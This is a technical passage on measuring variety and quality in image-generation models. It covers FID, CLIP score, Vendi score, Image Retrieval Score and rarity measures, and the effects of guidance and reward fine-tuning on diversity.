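FID is lowest at a guidance scale of 2 and almost equal at 1 and 4, although the pictures at 1 and 4 have opposite faults. At 1, which means no guidance, many pictures don't resemble the photographs, and precision is between 0.41 and 0.70 depending on the class. Recall is high at 0.75, but part of that may be an artifact. Recall counts a photograph as covered if it falls inside a ball around a generated picture, and the balls around outlying pictures can be wide enough to include photographs unlike them. At 4, most pictures are plausible, but they cover only a quarter of the photographs.

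Results for single classes are more extreme. In one class at guidance 8, precision was 0.89 and recall 0.025, so only about a dozen of the 500 photographs were close enough to a generated picture to count toward recall. In another, recall dropped from 0.81 at guidance 1 to 0.07 at guidance 8, but FID improved from 40.9 to 38.4. Choosing between those two settings by FID would therefore favour the one that had lost nearly all the variety.

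Giving up diversity also eventually stops improving fidelity. Between guidance scales of 4 and 8, recall fell in every class and precision fell in five of the six. Even at the setting with the best FID, recall had already dropped by 0.2 and every class was too narrow according to ZID.

Chen found the same pattern in SiT-XL/2, a related model, with guidance up to 16. FID was again lowest near a guidance of 2. At 16 it was worse than at 1 for five of the six classes, but better for the sixth (107.2 compared with 125.8). By ZID, the pictures in every class were too varied at 1 and not varied enough at 4 and above.

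Five hundred pictures is a small sample for FID, and small samples bias it slightly in favour of less varied sets. Chen's data on BigGAN, with 450 pictures, may indicate the size of this effect. Mild truncation, which like guidance makes pictures more typical, improved FID from 90.0 to 88.7, while KID, which doesn't have this bias, worsened from 0.0075 to 0.0108. The best guidance for a large sample may therefore be a little lower than 2. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) reported an FID of 3.83 for SiT on 50,000 pictures, using the model's tuned guidance setting of 1.5.

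### What the average CLIP score leaves out

Evaluations of text-to-image models usually report the CLIP score alongside FID. The CLIP score does not detect repeated pictures because it scores each image separately and averages the results. If every vector has length 1, the average cosine between the prompt and the images equals the dot product of the prompt's vector with the average image vector. The score therefore depends only on the average image vector's position along the prompt's direction, and images can spread out or bunch together in the hundreds of other directions of CLIP's space without changing it.

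A generator gets the highest possible CLIP score by repeating its single best-matching picture for each prompt, so variety can only lower the score. Suppose CLIP gives pictures of perched birds a cosine of 0.33 with the prompt "a bird" and pictures of birds in flight 0.27. Multiplied by 100, the score is 33.0 for generator C, which makes only perched birds, 32.4 for the perfect copy A, 30.0 for the even mixture B, and 27.0 for D, which makes only birds in flight.

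The evidence for how large the penalty is on rare but valid pictures is indirect. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) measured how common an image looks to CLIP, which it calls conformity. Pictures that two older generators made from COCO captions were less diverse than real photographs. So real photographs include some that CLIP's features treat as unusual, but the comparison does not show that these match their captions less well.

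*Learning to Generate Semantic Layouts for Higher Text-Image Correspondence in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) found that Cityscapes, a collection of urban driving photographs, forms its own cluster in CLIP's features, far from COCO and ImageNet. As guidance rose on Cityscapes, FID and CLIP score fluctuated without a consistent trend. CLIP scores thus seem least reliable for images unlike those CLIP was trained on, which probably include rare renderings.

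There is better evidence for CLIP's other faults. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested image models on cultural content from several countries, partly by editing pictures repeatedly. People's quality ratings fell by 44% on average, while the CLIP score rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2 on the paper's scale. The correlation between the two was 0.42. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) found a similar correlation, about 0.4, between CLIP similarity and people's ratings of how well AI-made artworks followed their prompts.

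Text inside an image can mislead CLIP. *Scendi Score* (2024) printed the words "cassette player" over photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and CLIP's features then reflected the words instead of the objects. As a result, diversity scores such as recall and Coverage responded only weakly as the set included more classes.

### Plotting FID against CLIP score

Raising guidance often improves the CLIP score and worsens FID, so a single pair of scores is not enough to judge a model. Researchers therefore plot FID against CLIP score, with one point for each guidance scale. If one model's curve lies below another's throughout, that model has the lower FID at every CLIP score.

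The same benchmark that tested SiT scored four models against ImageNet at two settings each, which gives a rough idea of such curves. PickScore is the output of a network that predicts which picture users would prefer.

| Model | Guidance | FID | CLIP score | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | 1.5 | 3.83 | 30.00 | 20.17 |
| SiT | 7 | 22.44 | 31.34 | 20.84 |
| RAE | 1.42 | 2.61 | 30.31 | 20.43 |
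| RAE | 7 | 11.60 | 31.33 | 20.58 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 3.5 | 20.14 | 32.10 | 22.04 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7 | 20.81 | 31.96 | 21.78 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 3.5 | 25.67 | 30.96 | 22.13 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 7 | 28.45 | 30.36 | 21.79 |

SiT and RAE, which generate ImageNet images by class, show the expected trade-off. For the two text-to-image models, doubling the guidance made all three scores slightly worse, so the CLIP score does not keep rising as guidance increases.

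A curve also shows when a new sampling method only strengthens guidance. *Guidance Matters* (2026) found that many methods do only that. For each of eight new methods on Stable Diffusion XL, it measured how far the method's prediction at each step went in the ordinary guidance direction, to find the equivalent guidance scale. It then compared the method with plain guidance at that scale, using automatic scores that include HPS v2, another predictor of human preference.

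On 3,200 prompts, a method called CFG++ beat plain guidance at a scale of 5.5 on 83% of prompts, as judged by HPS v2. Against plain guidance at 9.08, its equivalent scale, it won on 66%. To show that stronger guidance can pass for a better method, the paper invented a sham method that randomly blanks out words of the prompt to make a third, weaker prediction. The sham won on 67% of prompts against the usual setting and 47% against its equivalent scale. Z-Sampling, a real method, still won on 72% against its equivalent scale, so stronger guidance did not account for all the improvement.

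Even a full curve of FID against CLIP score can miss a lack of variety within each caption, because evaluators commonly generate one picture per caption for thousands of different captions. A generator could always return the same picture for a given caption, with that picture chosen as if by one random draw from the real pictures that fit. Its 30,000 pictures for 30,000 captions would look just like a perfect generator's, so its FID and CLIP score would both be excellent, but a user who asked for ten pictures for one caption would get ten copies. Detecting this requires several pictures for each caption and a score that compares them with one another.

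Combining FID and CLIP score into one number doesn't help much either. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) tuned a weighted sum of the two on COCO, where it matched people's rankings 60% of the time. On a second dataset, the sum matched them 30% of the time, which was worse than either score alone.

*Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* proposes dividing FID by the square of the CLIP score, but CLIP scores vary so little between models that the ratio mostly reflects FID. Lower ratios are better, yet the ratio is 42 for a one-step generator with visibly distorted pictures and 195 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, whose pictures are coherent. Part of that gap is unfair to Stable Diffusion, which received only class names as prompts.

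Replacing FID with a diversity score can leave distorted images undetected. *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs in Text-to-Image Models via Pareto Frontiers* (2025) plotted CLIP score against entropy, its measure of fairness. One model, DeCoDi, beat nearly every setting of the other models on both axes, but its images were visibly distorted. The paper suggests adding FID as a third axis.

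### Reward fine-tuning builds the loss into the model

A user can turn guidance down, but the effects of fine-tuning stay in the model. Developers often fine-tune text-to-image models to raise a predicted preference score such as PickScore. One popular method, GRPO, generates a group of images for a prompt, scores each, and trains the model to make those above the group's average more likely.

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to two versions of Stable Diffusion and measured variety on a fixed set of prompts. The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, rescaled from 0 to 1, as the reward.

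| Model | Reward | DreamSim diversity | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.17 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 36.2 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 39.1 |
| DRIFT (their method) | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 44.0 |

Reward quadrupled while the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct pictures, halved. The older Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost as much variety. Passaro and colleagues point out that DreamSim diversity equals 1 minus the squared length of the average feature vector, so identical pictures, whose average vector has length 1, score 0. The base model's recall of exactly 1.00 suggests that its own pictures served as the reference. A fresh sample from the same model would have scored lower, but that difference is far too small to explain the fall to 0.07.

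The KL penalty barely helped, because under the exp(r/β) rule a small penalty weight β still allows a large shift. If a perched bird earns a reward of 1.0 and a bird in flight earns 0.9, the share in flight falls from 10% to 3.9% at β = 0.1, 1.5% at β = 0.05 and below 0.1% at β = 0.02. As β approaches zero, only the picture with the highest reward remains.

Liu and colleagues identify a second cause, which is that training uses only images made by the current model. Once the model stops producing a rare kind of image, the penalty has no examples through which to restore it. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) adds that the reward model scores each image separately, so the tenth near-copy of an image scores as high as the first.

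Its remedy is to sort each prompt's pictures into clusters and give a bonus to those in small clusters. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, defines the bonus as λ divided by the cluster's size, so a picture alone in its cluster gets the full λ and one of eight similar pictures gets an eighth of it. A ruined picture may well be alone in its cluster and get the full bonus too. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with noisy outputs earning exaggerated diversity rewards, so they capped their own bonus.

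The kinds of image that remain depend on which images the reward model scores highly. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that preference models rate more attractive faces higher even in pictures with visible artifacts, and that models tuned on such preferences can favor an attractive face over following the prompt. Ordinary-looking people then become rare in the output for reasons unrelated to the data.

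Variety has also shrunk between generations of commercial-scale models. In *Composing People Together*, Peng, Hariharan and Averbuch-Elor (2026) generated five pictures for each prompt describing several people interacting. They used a vision-language model to judge whether the pictures matched the prompt. One of their diversity scores, GRADE, measures how much the answers vary to questions about features the prompt leaves open.

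| Model | Pictures matching a short prompt | GRADE diversity |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL (older) | 55% | 0.39 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 68% | 0.27 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 71% | 0.31 |

The models differ in size, training data and much else, so the table doesn't show which change reduced the variety. Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, report that FLUX.1-dev gives nearly redundant pictures for "a portrait photo of a woman". Adding random noise to the network's internal features made the pictures more varied, with only mild artifacts. Better prompt matching also doesn't always come with less variety. Peng and colleagues' own generator, which plans people's poses and adds them one at a time, matched 84% of short prompts and had a GRADE score of 0.55.

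### When strong guidance is what the user wants

A designer who needs one clear picture of three red apples on a blue plate has little use for the full range of apple photographs. In Chen's sweep, more than 40% of DiT's pictures without guidance fell outside the estimated support of the photographs, and this designer would have no use for them. In the table of FID and CLIP scores, the setting with the better FID had the lower PickScore for both SiT and RAE, so tuning guidance for FID would have meant choosing pictures that people would probably like less.

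Some of the gain reflects greater accuracy rather than the vivid colours that people tend to prefer. *Guidance Matters* also used GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures contain the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. With plain guidance, Stable Diffusion XL scored 55.8% at its usual setting of 5.5. Its scores at eight higher settings, from about 6 to 16, were all better, but the gains were small and uneven, ranging from 56.1% to 59.6%.

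Preference scores are weaker evidence for users who want several pictures to choose from, because they rate each picture separately and don't measure how similar the pictures are. These users can still use strong guidance. Peng and colleagues also tested FLUX.1-dev with a method that generates extra candidates and keeps a varied group. GRADE diversity rose from 0.31 to 0.54, while the share of pictures matching a short prompt fell only from 71% to 70%. Selecting a group this way takes more computing time. When Bhat and colleagues tested group selection, they started from 64 or 128 candidates to end up with eight pictures.

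## Counting distinct images with the Vendi score

Choosing a varied group from many candidates wastes most of the pictures. Other methods change the generation process so that the images in a batch, which are produced together for one prompt, differ from the start. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* tests one such method on three text-to-image models and evaluates it mainly with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains. The score requires only a way to measure how similar two images are, not real photographs or probability densities.

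### From similarities to a number of images

In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) adapted the idea from ecology. Ecologists often express a habitat's diversity as an effective number of species, which is e raised to the entropy of the species' shares. Four equally common species give an effective number of 4. If one of the four makes up nearly the whole population, the number is just over 1.

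Images don't come sorted into species, so Friedman and Dieng start from similarities. For n images, they make an n × n table of the similarity of every pair, often the cosine between feature vectors, with 1 for each image compared with itself. They divide the table by n and calculate its eigenvalues λ, which measure how much of the set lies along each of its independent directions. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of the species' shares:

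Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

| Four images | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| all alike | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| three alike, one different | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 1.75 |
| two pairs | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
| all different | 0.25 each | 4 |

In the bird example, suppose two pictures have similarity 1 if they show the same pose and 0 otherwise. The Vendi score is then 1.38 for generator A, 2 for B, and 1 for both C and D. B ranks first, and making only rare images does not raise D's score. This ranking is right if the aim is exploration.

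A simpler measure is the mean pairwise distance, the average difference between two images in a set, but it can miss variety that the Vendi score detects. Suppose two pictures show a perched bird in a garden and two show a bird in flight over the sea. Pictures that share both pose and setting have similarity 1, those that share one have 0.5, and those that share neither have 0. The average similarity over the four-by-four table of comparisons is 0.5. If the four pictures instead show all four combinations of pose and setting, the average is still 0.5, but the Vendi score rises from 2 to 2.83.

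Of the molecule generators that Friedman and Dieng compared, one ranked among the most diverse by average difference but last by Vendi score, because its output contained clusters of exact duplicates and the clusters were very different from one another.

Mean similarity, the simpler measure, may be enough for tracking a single model through training. Koddenbrock, Rapp and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy*, trained a diffusion model to generate microscope images of microtubules, thin filaments found in cells. The correlation between mean similarity and Vendi score had a magnitude of 0.98. Late in training, the textures became nearly uniform, and mean similarity rose to 0.93, compared with 0.88 among real images. The Fréchet distance in DINOv2 features did not reflect this loss of diversity. It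 was lower, and so better, for the final model (0.07) than for an earlier one whose images were as varied as real ones (0.14).

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 diversity measures on artificial data and Wikipedia text, but not on images. They varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, and how far apart the categories were. Several measures did better than mean pairwise distance on all three, and graph entropy did best overall.

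### Pushing five pictures apart

The DetNO method in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* adjusts a diffusion model's starting noise before ordinary sampling begins. The model's first denoising step gives a rough guess at the finished picture, including its layout and main colours. DetNO makes this guess for every picture in the batch, smooths the guesses, and builds a table of the similarities between them. It then changes the noise in three small steps to raise the logarithm of the table's determinant. This determinant is the squared volume that the batch spans in a feature space, and it is zero if two pictures coincide. A second term keeps each guess close to its original version.

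For two pictures with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², and the push that separates them is proportional to 2s/(1 − s²). This factor is 9.5 at a similarity of 0.9 and 1.3 at 0.5, so the push weakens as the pictures become less similar. A method that adds up the similarities pushes equally hard at both values.

The evaluation used 2,000 captions from COCO. CNO, the closest competitor, also adjusts the starting noise but compares pictures in pairs.

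| Model and pictures per prompt | Vendi, ordinary | Vendi, CNO | Vendi, DetNO | Recall, ordinary and DetNO | Coverage, ordinary and DetNO | ImageReward, ordinary and DetNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, five | 4.735 | 4.768 | 4.802 | 0.606, 0.681 | 0.363, 0.357 | 0.109, 0.109 |
| SDXL, three | 2.856 | 2.875 | 2.892 | 0.668, 0.695 | 0.247, 0.236 | 0.778, 0.744 |
| SD3, five | 4.252 | 4.320 | 4.399 | 0.522, 0.544 | 0.248, 0.265 | 1.050, 1.011 |

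The gains look small because ordinary sampling already scores close to the maximum, which is the number of pictures. DetNO closed about a quarter of the gap on the first two models and a fifth on SD3. CNO closed about half as much. Particle Guidance, which pushes unfinished pictures apart during sampling, left the Vendi score almost unchanged.

*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* argues that scores without a reference set suit such methods better than recall and Coverage, which depend on overlap with a narrow set of COCO photographs. One good reason to agree is that COCO has one photograph for each caption, so the reference set doesn't show how much five pictures for the same caption should differ. In this experiment, though, recall and the Vendi score supported the same conclusion, since DetNO had the highest recall of all methods on all three models. Coverage fell slightly on two models and rose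 on SD3.

A separate test checked whether the extra variety was useful by training an image classifier on one real photograph and 16 generated pictures of each kind of animal. With DetNO's pictures, the classifier recognized 54.2% of pet breeds, compared with 52.2% with ordinary pictures, and 26.3% of bird species, compared with 24.6%. CNO's pictures also had a higher Vendi score than ordinary ones but gave no improvement, so a small rise in the score doesn't guarantee a more useful set.

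### Noise and broken pictures

Friedman and Dieng warn that a generator can get a high Vendi score by producing random noise, and recommend using a quality score as well. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues make the same point in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025).

The toy generators show how large the effect can be. Suppose we measure the similarity of two images with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2w²), where d is the distance between them and w is the width, which the user chooses. With unlimited samples, the scores are as follows.

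| Kernel width w | A | B | C and D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 2.00 | 1 | 8.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.38 | 2.00 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.64 | 1 | 1.3 |

There are only two kinds of valid image, but generator E, whose output is nearly all nonsense, has a Vendi score of 8.2 with the narrowest kernel. With the widest kernel, E scores lower than B, but it doesn't score lower than A, the perfect copy, at any width.

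In real models, damage to the images can raise or lower the Vendi score. When *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* removed the term that holds pictures near their original versions, the Vendi score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 4.802 to 4.811. This was the highest of any variant, so ranking by Vendi score alone would have selected it, even though ImageReward fell from 0.109 to −0.049. On SD3, the same change produced corrupted colours and cartoon-like pictures.

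But making the starting noise 1.5 times as strong lowered ImageReward to −2.28 and the Vendi score to 3.14. The resulting pictures were broken in similar ways. Their precision, a common fidelity score, was 0.998, so it would not have caught the damage either. Checking quality requires another measure, such as ImageReward or human judgment.

### Features, batch size and rare kinds

The score depends just as much on the feature network. The same five pictures score 4.80 if the network gives every pair a cosine similarity of 0.15, and 1.48 if it gives every pair 0.9. So comparing the 4.7 for five COCO pictures with the roughly 1.5 that De Santi and colleagues reported for 300 architecture pictures is little help in judging which set is more varied.

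Scoring real images the same way gives a baseline for generated ones. With Inception features, Friedman and Dieng found a score of 19.5 for CIFAR-10 and 16.9 for the best of three generators trained on it. On all four datasets they tested, every generator scored below the real data.

Small batches also limit what the score can detect. Five random pictures from a generator with ten equally common kinds contain 4.10 different kinds on average, compared with 4.90 for 100 kinds and 4.99 for 1,000. A batch of five therefore hardly distinguishes a generator with 100 kinds from one with 1,000. It also often misses rare kinds, since a kind that makes up 10% of the output is absent from 59% of such batches. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* tested batches of 3 to 16 pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that DetNO's lead over CNO grew steadily with batch size.

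Larger samples help only if the score stops changing as the sample grows. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (Ospanov and Farnia, 2024) reports the score for increasingly large samples of ImageNet photographs. With cosine similarity and DINOv2 features, it had almost stopped changing at 5,000 images, because 768-dimensional features give the similarity matrix at most 768 non-zero eigenvalues. With a Gaussian kernel, which has no such limit, the score was still rising at 20,000 images. Computing it for many more images is impractical because the work grows with the cube of the sample size.

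A truncated version of the Vendi score keeps only the t largest eigenvalues and spreads the sum of the rest evenly over them. With t set to 10,000, this score levelled off soon after 10,000 images. The paper that proposes it also proves that a related score, RKE, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues, converges for any kernel.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) derives a family of scores, including RKE, from ecologists' other effective numbers. A setting called the order determines how much rare kinds count. Generator A scores 2 at order 0, which counts every kind equally, 1.38 at order 1 (the ordinary Vendi score), 1.22 at order 2 (RKE) and 1.11 at infinite order. RKE is stable, but it is less useful for studying rare images because squaring makes small eigenvalues count for very little.

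### Variety that the prompts asked for

A set of pictures can be varied simply because the prompts were. A generator that always produces the same picture for a given prompt would still score 1,000 on 1,000 unrelated prompts. *Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) tested this with Stable Diffusion XL and ten kinds of animal. One set of prompts named the animal, and the other left it unspecified. The ordinary Vendi score rose with the number of animals in both cases, so it could not show whether the variety came from the prompts or the model.

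The conditional score divides the Vendi score of the image-prompt pairs by that of the prompts alone. Suppose two unrelated prompts have two pictures each. If the two pictures for each prompt are identical, the score is 2/2 = 1, and if they are completely different, it is 4/2 = 2. The conditional score needs large samples. It converged only after truncation, and then it needed 15,000 images. For small batches, it is simpler to calculate the ordinary score for each prompt and average the results, as *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* does.

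Mixing the two kinds of variety can reverse a ranking. In *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scored generators that make ImageNet images by class, with an equal number from each of the 1,000 classes. IRS is their own diversity score, explained below.

| Generator | FID | Recall | Vendi score | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | 26.09 | 0.21 | 126.9 | 0.16 |
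| DiT-XL/2, 512 pixels | 22.99 | 0.27 | 129.0 | 0.21 |
| EDM-2-XS | 3.79 | 0.65 | 72.4 | 0.46 |
| EDM-2-XXL | 2.87 | 0.71 | 82.5 | 0.75 |

LDM and DiT have the highest Vendi scores and the lowest recall. Their precision of 0.96 suggests strong guidance, which would push the classes further apart and make the images within each class more alike. The Vendi score is computed over all classes together, so the greater separation between classes can hide the loss of variety within them. EDM-2-XXL's low FID suggests that real photographs would have a Vendi score closer to its 82.5 than to DiT's score. If so, DiT's images would count as more varied than real photographs.

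### Truncated CLIP entropy

Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SwiftExplorer*, judge variety partly by truncated CLIP entropy. This score fits a normal distribution to the CLIP features of the pictures and calculates its entropy along the K directions with the most variance:

TCE = (K/2) ln(2πe) + ½ Σ ln λᵢ

Here λ₁ to λ_K are the K largest eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix. The sum stops at K because n images have variance in at most n − 1 directions, and a direction with no variance would make the sum minus infinity. The sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a determinant, so this score resembles the quantity DetNO maximises.

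Duplicates affect truncated CLIP entropy far more than they affect the Vendi score. If two of five otherwise unrelated images become identical, the Vendi score falls from 5 to 3.79, while truncated CLIP entropy with K = 4 falls to minus infinity. Truncated CLIP entropy also has no natural maximum, and its value changes with K, so results are comparable only at the same K.

The score also relies on the covariance, as FID does. With the single feature of the bird example, it gives 0.215 nats to both A and E, and 0.726 to B. The Vendi score can separate A from E, but it ranks them in the wrong order.

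### Finding the nearest real photograph

Unlike the Vendi score, the Image Retrieval Score (IRS) uses a reference set. Dombrowski and colleagues match each generated picture with the most similar photograph in the training set and count how many different photographs come up. If a generator were equally likely to match any photograph and made as many pictures as there are photographs, it would match about 63% of them, because some would come up more than once. A generator with less variety produces more repeats, so one can use the number of repeats, even in a fairly small sample, to estimate how many photographs it would ever match.

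The estimate also needs a baseline, because new real photographs match some training photographs more often than others. If every training photograph were equally likely to be matched, using twice as many real queries as training photographs would find 86.5% of them. In the supplement to *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, real ImageNet images found between 41% and 73%, and both extremes came from the same network, data2vec, with two different distance measures. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore divide the generator's estimate by the estimate for real images.

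After this correction, the best ImageNet generator reached 77% of the variety of real images. The smallest EDM-2 model reached 46% and the largest 75%, although their FIDs differed by less than one point. IRS fell almost linearly as the researchers removed classes from a set of real photographs. Recall never rose above about 0.8, even with all classes present.

The percentages are less reliable than they appear. At least five of nine feature networks agreed on the nearest photograph for only 3.4% of ImageNet images. One of the paper's own face generators had a corrected score of 1.51, which would mean that its images were about 50% more varied than real faces. That generator took features of the training photographs as input, which may have helped it match more of them than new real photographs could.

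IRS also depends on how often a generator makes each kind of image. If each picture is equally likely to match any photograph of its pose, then at the sampling rate used for ImageNet, generator B would score about 0.37, because its pictures of flying birds keep matching the same few photographs. Generator C, which makes no flying birds, would score 0.90. A low IRS can therefore come from making rare images too often. IRS doesn't measure image quality, since even a ruined picture has a nearest photograph.

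### Agreement with people

Albuquerque and colleagues tested the Vendi score against human judgements of variety. They collected 24,591 ratings comparing sets of eight pictures from five text-to-image models. Each comparison covered one object and one feature that should vary, such as the colour of an apple.

In a pilot study with known answers, people did no better than guessing when nobody told them which feature to look for, choosing correctly in 26.7% of comparisons between sets of eight images. They were right 53.3% of the time when told the feature, and 77.9% when they also had to count its different values. People's general impressions of variety are therefore a poor standard for judging a metric.

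When people judged one of two sets to be more varied, that set also had the higher Vendi score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to about 80% for the quarter of comparisons with the largest differences in the counts. No feature network was clearly better than the others overall. The score was also poor at identifying equally varied sets.

The Vendi score struggles to measure variety in a particular feature that a user specifies. Eight red flowers of different species and eight roses of different colours may both score highly, but only the roses vary in colour. One attempted fix used networks that take a question as well as a picture. Asking about the relevant feature worked no better than asking an unrelated question, where the Eiffel Tower is, so the networks were probably ignoring the question.

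Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that can read images, did better when instructed to count the different values of the named feature. It was more accurate than the human raters on the pictures with known answers. A count of values is easier to interpret than an effective number of images, but this method works only for features that someone has named, and a rare kind of image may differ in a feature that nobody listed.

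## Steering a generator towards rare images, and checking that it got there

Developers can also look for rare images without naming the features that make them rare. They score how unusual each image is, then steer the generator towards high scores during sampling. Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*. Their method changes only the sampling, whereas De Santi and colleagues fine-tuned the model to explore.

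Ordinary sampling eventually produces rare images, because a well-trained diffusion model copies the data's proportions, but it does so slowly. Sehwag and colleagues measured how long one graphics processor needs to collect 5,000 ImageNet pictures of a given rarity. For a mildly unusual range, generating pictures and discarding the rest took 1.99 days, about the same as steering (1.88). For the rarest range they tested, generating and discarding took 16.79 days, compared with 2.78 for steering.

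### The hardness score and the two pushes

Sehwag and colleagues first considered the diffusion model's own estimate of how probable an image is, and found it a poor guide to rarity. They turned to the features of an image classifier instead, and treated the features of each class as a normal distribution. An image's hardness score is its surprise under the distribution for its class:

H(x, y) = ½ [ (f(x) − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_y) + ln det Σ_y + k ln 2π ]

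Here f(x) is the image's feature vector, k is the number of features, and μ_y and Σ_y are the mean and covariance of the features in class y. In the toy example, the bird class has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.3, so a perched bird has a hardness of −0.23 and a bird in flight has 4.2, which is the right order. But an image at −0.8, which shows nothing recognizable, also has a hardness of 4.2, and an image at 2 has 19.8.

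At every denoising step, the sampler adds two small pushes to the partly denoised picture. One, with strength α, makes the picture harder for its own class relative to the other classes. The other, with strength β, makes a second classifier more likely to label the picture as a real photograph. To train that classifier, Sehwag and colleagues generated as many pictures as the training set contains, 1.2 million for ImageNet. They also rescaled both pushes so that α and β have comparable effects at every step.

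In practice, Sehwag and colleagues steer with a simpler score, replacing the inverse covariance in the hardness formula with the identity matrix. This reduces hardness to half the squared distance from the class mean, plus a constant. They made the change because pictures early in the generation process are almost pure noise, and their features vary so little that the inverse covariance makes the steering unstable.

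With β at zero, raising α from 0 to 1 shifted the pictures towards higher hardness, as intended. Small values of α gave good pictures, but large values gave very poor ones, because a badly drawn picture also has a high hardness score. In the bird example, α alone would push a picture past the flying birds at 1 towards 2. Sehwag and colleagues then fixed α at 0.5 and raised β from 0 to 2, which improved precision. They chose 0.5 for both α and β.

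### Why the hardness score cannot be the only test

A sampler steered to increase hardness will score well on it whether its images are rare or broken. Hardness can also rise in images that are neither. Sehwag and colleagues noticed that stronger steering sometimes changed the colours, zoomed in or swapped the background, and they warn that removing the background alone could greatly reduce an image's likelihood in feature space, which raises its hardness.

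They therefore recomputed hardness with networks other than the one used for steering, and added two measures that don't assume a normal distribution. One is the average distance to the five nearest real images. The other is the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated an image is with how isolated its neighbours are. They applied all three to 50,000 steered ImageNet pictures, ordinary samples from the same model, real validation photographs and pictures from BigGAN.

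Ordinary samples had nearly the same spread of scores as the photographs, while the steered pictures scored higher on all three measures, with the largest difference in neighbour distance. Sehwag and colleagues describe GANs such as BigGAN as covering rare regions poorly, although they write once in their results that BigGAN's images are mostly in low-density regions, which looks like a slip. The agreement of the three measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all depend on distances in a classifier's features. A picture without its background could score higher on all of them.

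They also tested for memorized images, because a model that sees few examples of a rare kind might reproduce them. The average distance from a steered picture to its nearest training photograph was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for real validation photographs. Copies would have a distance near zero. A few copies would barely change the average, so they also inspected the 500 closest of some 60 billion pairs by eye. These pairs shared shapes and textures, but none was a copy.

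A broken picture can be as far from the training photographs as an original one, so this test doesn't measure quality. Some steered pictures were also closest to photographs of a different class. Sehwag and colleagues attribute this to poor features in regions with little data, but the α push may contribute, since it favours pictures that resemble other classes more than their own.

### Neighbour distance, local outlier factor and Rarity Score

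Later work usually adds a third neighbour-based measure, Rarity Score. All three start from R(r), the distance from a real image r to its k-th nearest real neighbour, or from similar distances. Writing d for distance in feature space, the average k-nearest-neighbour distance of a generated image x is

kNN(x) = average of d(x, r) over the k real images r nearest to x

The local outlier factor takes three steps:

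reach(x, r) = max(d(x, r), R(r))

A(x) = average of reach(x, r) over the k real images r nearest to x

LOF(x) = A(x) × average of 1/A(r) over the same k images

A value near 1 means that x is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a higher value means that it is more isolated. Rarity Score uses the balls from the precision metric, in which each real image r has a ball of radius R(r):

Rarity(x) = the smallest R(r) among the balls that contain x

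An image outside every ball has no Rarity Score.

The five real photographs used earlier to explain precision have feature values of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the one at 10 shows a rare subject. With k = 2, five generated images would score as follows.

| Generated image | kNN distance | Local outlier factor | Rarity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, good and common | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 10.5, good and rare | 4.0 | 3.1 | 8 |
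| 7, nonsense | 3.5 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 15, nonsense | 8.5 | 4.0 | 8 |
| 25, nonsense | 18.5 | 7.4 | none |

Neighbour distance and local outlier factor both rank the nonsense at 15 and 25 above the good rare picture, and they score the nonsense at 7 almost as high as that picture. Rarity Score gives the pictures at 7, 10.5 and 15 the same value. It gives no score to the one at 25, so it has a crude fidelity check, but an average over the scored images doesn't show how many were left out.

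The local outlier factor can also miss rare images. If a collection has many flying birds, each one's neighbours are other flying birds that are just as spread out, so its factor is about 1, the same as a perched bird's.

A rarity score therefore needs a fidelity measure beside it. Precision is the usual choice, but it is weakest for rare images, because the wide balls around rare photographs also contain nonsense images, such as those at 7 and 15. ImageReward, human viewers or a program that tests validity would provide a more independent check.

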